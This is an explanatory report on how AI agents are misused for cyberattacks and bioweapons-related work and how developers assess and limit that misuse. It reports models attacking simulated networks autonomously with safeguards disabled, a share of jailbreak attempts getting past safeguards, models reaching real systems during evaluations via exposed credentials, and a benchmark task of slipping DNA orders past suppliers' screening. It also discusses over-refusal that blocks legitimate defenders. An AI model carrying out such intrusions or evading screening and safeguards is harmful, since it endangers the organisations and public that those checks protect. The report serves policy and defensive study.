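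Changes in detection alone could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk attackers, relative to low-risk ones. Suppose that Anthropic's users included 400 low-risk attackers and 400 higher-risk ones in each half of the study (again, the numbers are invented). If Anthropic caught 200 of the low-risk attackers and 100 of the higher-risk ones in the first half, the higher-risk share would be 33%. If it again caught 200 low-risk attackers in the second half, it would have to catch about 255 higher-risk ones for their share to reach 56%.

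Detection could have improved that much within six months, but that would be a large improvement. Better detection more likely explains some of the rise than all of it.

Guru and colleagues cite other changes as evidence that attackers' behaviour really did shift. Between the two halves, attempts to find user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. Attackers may have been moving from preparation to live operations, but better detection of live operations would produce the same pattern.

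Improvements in the models could also have raised the scores. If a model released in December could do more than one released in June, the same person making the same request would have received more help and perhaps a higher score. That would be a real increase in risk, but not evidence that attackers had become more ambitious.

The study can't show how many attackers use AI either. Guru and colleagues write that the number is growing, but a selected subset of one company's banned accounts is weak evidence for this.

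### Skill matters less than orchestration

Investigators have traditionally judged attackers partly by their technical skill. In this study, skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total, so that they wouldn't be comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in that score (0.28 squared).

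The number of techniques an attacker used was a similarly weak predictor of their risk score, with a correlation of 0.27. Attackers who used the ordinary chat interface had similar risk scores to those who used coding agents.

The weak link with skill fits the extortion cases, where people broke into systems they may not have understood. But the sample could understate the link, because the most skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection or may run their own models, and the study would then miss them. People's skill is also hard to judge from conversations in which a model does much of the technical work.

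Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. They use the term for how attackers arrange models and tools so that one stage of an attack leads to the next without a person. Their main example is the 2025 espionage group, which received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, comparable to dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that chooses its own next step, so a list of the group's techniques leaves out what was unusual about it.

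The argument is plausible but relies heavily on one group. The catalogue has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues couldn't count how many of the 832 accounts used it or test how well it predicts risk. If public frameworks keep spreading, orchestration may also become available to everyone and stop distinguishing the most dangerous attackers.

*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test that provides some independent support. Booz Allen, a consultancy, asked 18 models to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. When Booz Allen added inexpensive scaffolding, the gap between the models closed. Ranking models without scaffolding may therefore underestimate what attackers can do with a weaker one.

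### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. A range tests whether an agent can link dozens of steps across several computers, which matters more for a real break-in than solving isolated puzzles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that agents could not reliably complete long attacks. That finding no longer holds for the best models.

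| Month in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | None |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
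| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy: a hardened company network | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

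*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the May results included the first completion of the industrial range. Mythos Preview had failed there earlier because it got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so that failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI then built harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the newest one, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. An agent therefore has to find a weakness the designers didn't know they had left, whereas The Last Ones contained a route put there for the agent to find.

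Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault kept GPT-6 Astra from completing a twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range wasn't simply easy.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate work, administration and research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research area. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier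 ranges.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These costs cover only the use of the model, and a criminal would also have to obtain one that would carry out the attack.

### How far the test results apply to real attacks

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the December tests, so the tests measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Automated security software protected the computers, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them. AISI also switched off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

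A misconfigured router also helped the agents by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outward-facing computers. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do with some access to a hardened network, but weaker evidence of whether they could have got in from outside.

The simulated network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, which most organisations depend on. But real networks contain old equipment and forgotten accounts that can help an intruder, so it isn't clear whether the simulation was easier or harder to attack than a real network overall. AISI notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

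The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limitation. Zero Energy had some automated detection, but nobody was there to throw an intruder out. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. Evasion, or avoiding detection, matters most when a security team is watching, but it was the skill that improved least, from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra.

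Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. However, the evaluators used different targets, and "hardened" has no single meaning. A network with a carefully reviewed design can still have missing patches and nobody on duty. OpenAI also uses the word in defining its "Critical" level for cyber risk, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that level. Zero Energy tested a very similar ability, though against only one simulated target.

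Some evidence comes from outside the simulations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. These incidents weren't misuse. In most of them the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so they show that agents can get into real systems but not that they can defeat strong defences.

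Attack numbers rose later than test scores did. In late September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. By November 24, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is valuable evidence because the NCSC doesn't sell AI models and hears from victims regardless of which model the attackers used.

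The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed, largely because attackers could combine public attack frameworks with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access. The attacks behind the autumn's rise therefore required far less ability than the Astra models showed on Zero Energy.

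## How is the misuse of agents for cyberattacks limited?

AI companies limit misuse by controlling what each customer can get a model to do, and the organisations under attack make their own systems harder to break into. The companies block requests that are almost certainly malicious, ask people with ambiguous requests to prove who they are, and ban accounts they catch misusing the service. They have also given selected defenders early access to their strongest models. The companies' controls cannot stop someone who runs a downloaded model, as some of the attackers behind the autumn's rise did.

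### Why the wording of a request often isn't enough

A programmer and an attacker might both ask a model to find weaknesses in code. The right response depends on who owns the code and what the person plans to do with the answer, but the request doesn't include this information. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses a similar example to explain why restrictions have hindered good-faith security work.

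Users can lie if a model asks why they want help. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 guide to refusal policy, points out that they can claim to be testing their own systems or split a harmful job into steps that look harmless.

The content of a request still provides some evidence of misuse. Code that encrypts large parts of a file system in a non-standard way is probably ransomware. Irregular also recommends considering how advanced a request is. Anyone can look up what an undergraduate course teaches, so refusing to explain it achieves little. Expert techniques are harder to find elsewhere, and most people who need them work for organisations that can prove who they are. The age of a flaw also matters, because an exploit for one published yesterday is more dangerous than an exploit for one that most systems patched years ago.

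### Blocking requests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided risky requests into two categories. "Prohibited use," such as writing ransomware, has little or no defensive purpose. "High-risk dual use," such as exploiting a vulnerability, is work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic blocked both by default, but verified defenders could get the dual-use block lifted.

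OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, adds classifiers, and looks for abuse afterwards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests using jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got past the model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation doesn't estimate how often Astra's safeguards fail, because real attempts aren't independent and the classifiers may catch what the model lets through. It does show why a company should track accounts as well as individual requests. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, and OpenAI's monitoring considers more context for those users.

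A company can also have a weaker model answer a doubtful request instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that do this for some requests. A legitimate user flagged by mistake then gets a worse answer instead of none. This doesn't help defenders who need the stronger model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Fable 5 blocks dual-use cyber work, so these defenders have to apply for verification.

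### Verification programmes

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help detect or fix the flaw. For a verified user, the same model wrote the demonstration for a test server but would not use it on a live website. At the highest level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work, accepted that task as well. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to be more permissive, not more capable.

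Both companies now have several tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the help pages for OpenAI's Daybreak programme. The red teams in the table are people who test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, multi-factor sign-in |
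| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of expertise, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, checking flaws and patches | Organisations and individuals | Approval by OpenAI; individuals also need an identity check and a hardware security key |
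| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised tests, vulnerability research | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification |

A security firm can support its application for Red Team Access with one public credential, such as recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in the standard public catalogue. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. It keeps most members' data to look for misuse, and it requires separate approval before a firm uses its access to serve clients.

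Some organisations may fail verification for reasons unrelated to their skill. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that the company had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September. This figure shows the programme has reached many defenders, but not how well it keeps attackers out. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many approved users later turned out to be malicious and how many genuine defenders OpenAI rejected. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which leaves little time to examine each applicant. Red Team Access has a target of two weeks, and high demand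 has lengthened the reviews.

### Matching credentials to outputs

A tier gives its members access to a broad range of work, whether or not they need all of it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more precise system. Experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof of identity or training each one requires. As the model produced an answer, a classifier would identify the answer's category and the system would check the user's credentials. If the user lacked the right ones, the system could refuse and say which credential would unlock the answer. If the classifier was unsure, the system could answer but keep more detailed logs.

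In cybersecurity, general advice might be open to everyone, malware analysis might require an identity check, and writing a new exploit might require professional accreditation. The system would check the answer and the user's credentials, so the user's explanation would matter much less. Evading the checks by splitting up a project would also become harder, because many of the parts would need their own credential.

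Wybitul argues that the system would be a clear improvement if companies used it only for requests they already refuse, because users could either accept the refusal or get verified. Requiring credentials for answers that are now freely available would make those answers harder to get. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. A similarly crude rule for cybersecurity would probably affect many more, because so many people use these models to write software.

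Stealing credentials is a routine part of hacking, and an intruder who took over a verified tester's account would also get the tester's permissions. This is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, and why Anthropic requires members to replace the keys that connect their software to its models at least every seven days. These measures do little against a verified employee who decides to misuse the access.

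The system would also link people's identities to their questions, and Wybitul acknowledges the risks of surveillance and leaks. These risks are especially serious for security testers, whose records may describe weaknesses that their clients haven't fixed.

Certification requirements could also exclude small defenders. Some certifications aren't available in every country, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get them. Under existing programmes, individuals already can't apply for the higher tiers, however skilled they are, and a one-person firm without a public credential can't meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers.

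### Investigating and banning accounts

Some attackers will get past the blocks or pass verification, so companies also look for misuse that has already happened. Guru and colleagues report that automated safeguards and human investigators together identified the 832 accounts in their study. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so a company that monitored only its chatbot would miss most of this activity.

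Providers ban an account after at least some of the misuse has happened, but investigating the account can make the next attacker easier to catch. Anthropic expanded its classifiers to cover the techniques that Guru and colleagues linked to high-risk accounts. It also shares technical evidence with governments and other companies, which may help them spot an attacker who changes providers.

Illegal resale of access makes bans less effective. The AI company sees the reseller's account, which may mix requests from many people, and might not be able to tell which customer is attacking whom. Banning the reseller cuts off all its customers, but only until they find another reseller.

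### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similarly capable models. In June it added 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

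Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. Most of the findings were therefore useful, but a maintainer who trusted the severity ratings would have treated many less serious flaws as urgent.

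Repairs went much more slowly. The projects' maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6%, according to Anthropic's figures as quoted by Openwall (2026). Security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

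Anthropic explained that many of the reports were recent, that it was probably missing some patches, and that the maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic's business customers, which repair their own code, used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers, so this contrast supports the explanation that maintainers were overloaded. Anthropic later set up a fund of $35 million in Claude usage credits to help secure open-source software.

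Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to resolve. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but until Anthropic publishes them, outsiders have to trust its figures.

OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue afterwards, but by late 2026 Blue members could get Astra's reduced refusals only if their organisation also had Red approval.

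Companies can also share what a model finds without giving people direct access to the model. In August, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit. An attacker who scanned copied code might still learn something from the list of flaws, but the list is much less useful than an agent that can carry out an attack.

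### Do restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

Defenders who follow the rules have to stop when a model refuses, while attackers can look for another way. A company responding to a break-in can't wait two weeks for approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

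Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that sophisticated attackers can switch to downloadable models, whose safeguards are fairly easy to remove. Rescorla considers the safeguards on company-run models only "modestly effective" and thinks policy should focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

The case for restrictions is that they still make attacks harder. Rescorla acknowledges that attackers who switch to downloadable models must supply their own computing power and will get somewhat worse results. Less skilled attackers may not manage the switch. Verification also lets companies give defenders abilities they would otherwise have to withhold from everyone.

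The case for refusing requests seems convincing for the strongest models, because attackers can't easily replace what those models can do. It is much weaker for routine help that any downloadable model can provide, where a refusal delays the attacker by a few minutes and may delay the defender just as much. Companies would probably do better to answer more of the basic questions and concentrate their checks on advanced work, as Irregular recommended.

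### Protections outside the model

An organisation can protect itself without knowing which model an attacker uses, or whether the attacker uses AI at all. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC concluded in November 2026 that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. According to Martin, the NCSC's view is that AI gives organisations that neglect basic security less room for error.

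One of those basics is patching, which removes a known way in. Another is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access they need. Tighter limits might have contained the damage in the break-in where intruders used one stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Network monitoring can reveal an intruder who has already got in, but it helps only if somebody responds quickly, and in that break-in a response the next morning would have been far too late.

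Patching depends on coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a flaw tell the software's maker privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish the details. The usual limit is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. The delay after the patch gives users time to install it. This assumes attackers won't discover the same flaw in the meantime, which is riskier now that agents can search for flaws cheaply.

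In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, tested this system. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, but news of the flaws had already leaked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

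By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A website that took a week to install the fix was therefore exposed to working attacks. The lack of mass attacks is encouraging, but it's unclear whether fast patching, the temporary limits on access or luck prevented them.

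The NCSC's November finding covered attacks that used known weaknesses, but stronger agents may find new ones, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. On December 1, after AISI published those results, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Keeping a system out of attackers' reach protects it even from flaws that no defender has found yet, which fast patching can't do.

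## How is misuse in biology and chemistry assessed and limited?

Researchers can test an agent's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network, but they can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. Instead, they use substitutes such as exam questions, design work on a computer, written plans and safer laboratory tasks. Each substitute leaves out part of what a real attacker would have to do, and results differ a lot from one to another. For example, AI makes novices far better at answering biology questions, but a trial with 153 novices found no clear improvement in their laboratory work.

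### Testing the models themselves

The easiest tests to run measure knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). The Virology Capabilities Test is harder and covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The best model scored 43.8% on it, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

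The virologists scored low partly because an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement in a list. A high score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a novice would know what to ask or could put the answer into practice.

Agent benchmarks test whether a model can complete a task with software tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks related to obtaining and assembling DNA: designing fragments that a supplier could make, getting a sequence past suppliers' safety checks, and writing code for a laboratory robot. Each model tried each task ten times. Between 9 and 13 biologists with programming experience also did each task without AI.

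The models beat the median biologist on every task they did not refuse. On the robot task, the biologists averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two models got a perfect score in all ten runs. The models did worst at getting past the safety checks, for which there is no published procedure.

The gap may overstate the models' advantage over a working scientist. The biologists had at most five hours per task, and their total of 175 hours suggests most used nearly all of that time. Some failed because of errors in their code, which a colleague might have caught in a normal laboratory.

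The benchmark also tested safeguards with a safety-check task whose wording hid its purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still refused every time. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rarely refused.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive. They can find abilities that a fixed test would miss. But red-teaming alone can't establish uplift because it has no comparison group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

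Developers use such tests to decide how much protection a model needs. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but judged it to be below the threshold for helping make new ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI likewise treats the August versions of GPT-5.6 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

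Outside evaluators provide a partial check on these judgements. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, kept control of its methods for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from its model. But SecureBio warns in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often decide what evaluators may test and have no obligation to act on the findings.

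### Trials of people with and without AI

Early comparisons found little uplift. According to Chan and colleagues, an OpenAI study of 100 people found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant benefit over using the internet alone. A RAND Corporation exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

Three larger or longer studies came out in 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology tasks (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had people with minimal training write attack plans for fictional scenarios, and experts graded the plans. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The ranges in the table are 95% intervals,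 which show roughly how large or small the true effect could be.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | AI against internet only | Accuracy on eight sets of biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | 139 | AI against internet only | Experts' ratings of written plans | No measure met the criteria for uplift |
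| Gupta and colleagues, chemistry | 137 | AI against internet only | Experts' ratings of written plans | No measure met the criteria for uplift |
| Hong and colleagues, main result | 153 | AI and internet against internet only | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | 153 | AI and internet against internet only | Success on a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |

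Zhang and colleagues gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI beat experts using only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with the novices, who evidently didn't use them as well as they could have. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

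This is strong evidence that AI helps people answer difficult biology questions, but weaker evidence about people with no technical background, because 47 of the 57 participants had studied science or a related field and could program. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI, and a few participants found some of the test questions online.

Amazon's study counted an improvement as uplift only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise an existing plan. This standard makes a false alarm unlikely, but with about 45 people in each group, the study could miss a real effect. In chemistry, for example, AI improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science. Only the radiological plans met the full standard, and Amazon reported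 that they no longer did after it added safeguards.

The experts rated the instruction as good as an expert's in 69% of the AI-assisted chemistry plans and 19% of the biology plans. So a model can explain something well without making the user's plan much better than one based on a search engine. Amazon had an interest in the result because it was testing its own model before release, but the graders didn't know which plans had involved AI.

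The choice of comparison also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial in which Reflection, Beam's developer, compared the model with an existing one, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would add to the risk, although the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result. But if every developer compares its model with the previous one, each release could appear to add little while the total uplift over using the internet alone became large.

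### What happened in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using safer materials. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Four of those 77 completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI.

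Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the groups performed equally well.

Other results favoured AI. People with access to it got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The pooled estimate in the table comes from an analysis added after the trial. It is consistent with no effect, but an uplift of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely for those users and models. The strongest models of late 2026 could well provide more uplift.

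In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a larger, fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that even a large gain in novices' skill would not raise the risk in proportion.

### Why success on a computer need not carry over

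Experts write benchmark questions, so the questions already contain the right technical terms and details. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what went wrong, describe it and notice when the model's answer is mistaken. When the task was to choose DNA and materials, the models often gave wrong answers. Novices with AI ordered their materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right ones.

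Text is also a poor way to teach some physical skills. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how to handle a sample without contaminating it. A novice who doesn't know what healthy cells look like may also not realise there is a problem to ask about. Models can interpret photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one.

Small gains could in principle compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. But the trial's pooled estimate for completing the three core tasks was only 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35). Presumably the tasks weren't independent, because people who were good at one were often good at the others.

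Laboratory work may still be less of a barrier than many people assume. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although experts had expected the task to depend heavily on hands-on training. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because researchers exaggerate how much practical know-how the work requires.

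Novices may not be the most important group to test. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. However, the participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which someone working in secret would have to obtain.

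### What automated laboratories could change

An agent connected to laboratory robots could do some of the physical work that novices find hard. Liu and colleagues tested this with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. A person showed the model photographs of a robot's work surface and gave it the instructions for a routine DNA assembly kit. The model wrote the robot's code, and the person ran it and sent any error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the intended DNA.

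The model did better with the real robot than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues think this was because the person kept running the code until the errors were gone, whereas in the simulation the model didn't always check its work. Quick feedback helped, as it does in hacking, but it was about errors in the code, not in the biology.

Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, in which agents direct a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as a person does. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 suggest changes to a laboratory procedure, analyse the results and try again over several rounds. A system that can repeat this cycle on its own could replace some of the patience and judgement the work now requires, as well as the manual skill.

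These systems still need people to buy equipment, set it up and supply materials. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen and taking it through successful laboratory tests. A company that uses robots to run experiments for customers can check what they order, but outsiders would not necessarily see what a privately owned robot was doing.

### How developers try to limit misuse

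The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by what they do. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models.

| Purpose | Example in biology | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the model can do | Leave dangerous material out of its training data | This can also remove knowledge needed for vaccines, and further training may restore the ability |
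| Shape how the model responds | Train it to refuse requests about weapons | The knowledge remains, and some jailbreaks work |
| Detect misuse and intervene | Use classifiers and review suspicious accounts | Harmful work can look like ordinary research |
| Control access | Check users' identities or block some countries | People can hide their location, and checks burden honest users |
| Strengthen other defences | Share information with governments and other organisations | The recipients have to act on it |

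Some ideas in the taxonomy would create new risks. For instance, a developer could give suspected attackers subtly wrong information, but a legitimate researcher flagged by mistake would get it too.

The Forum recommends combining several safeguards that fail independently, so that a person who gets past one is likely to meet another. But one trick can defeat several at once. Buying access through a reseller, for example, weakens identity checks, regional blocks and account monitoring.

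Specialised biological models are harder to protect than chatbots, and safeguards on a company's chatbot don't cover them. Many of these models work with genetic or protein sequences, so the user may never state a purpose in words. Chan and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but that other researchers restored some of the missing ability with further training. They also cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of those it examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

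### Five cases from Anthropic

The five biology cases in Anthropic's September report show how some of these safeguards worked in practice. Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of intending harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. It also said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

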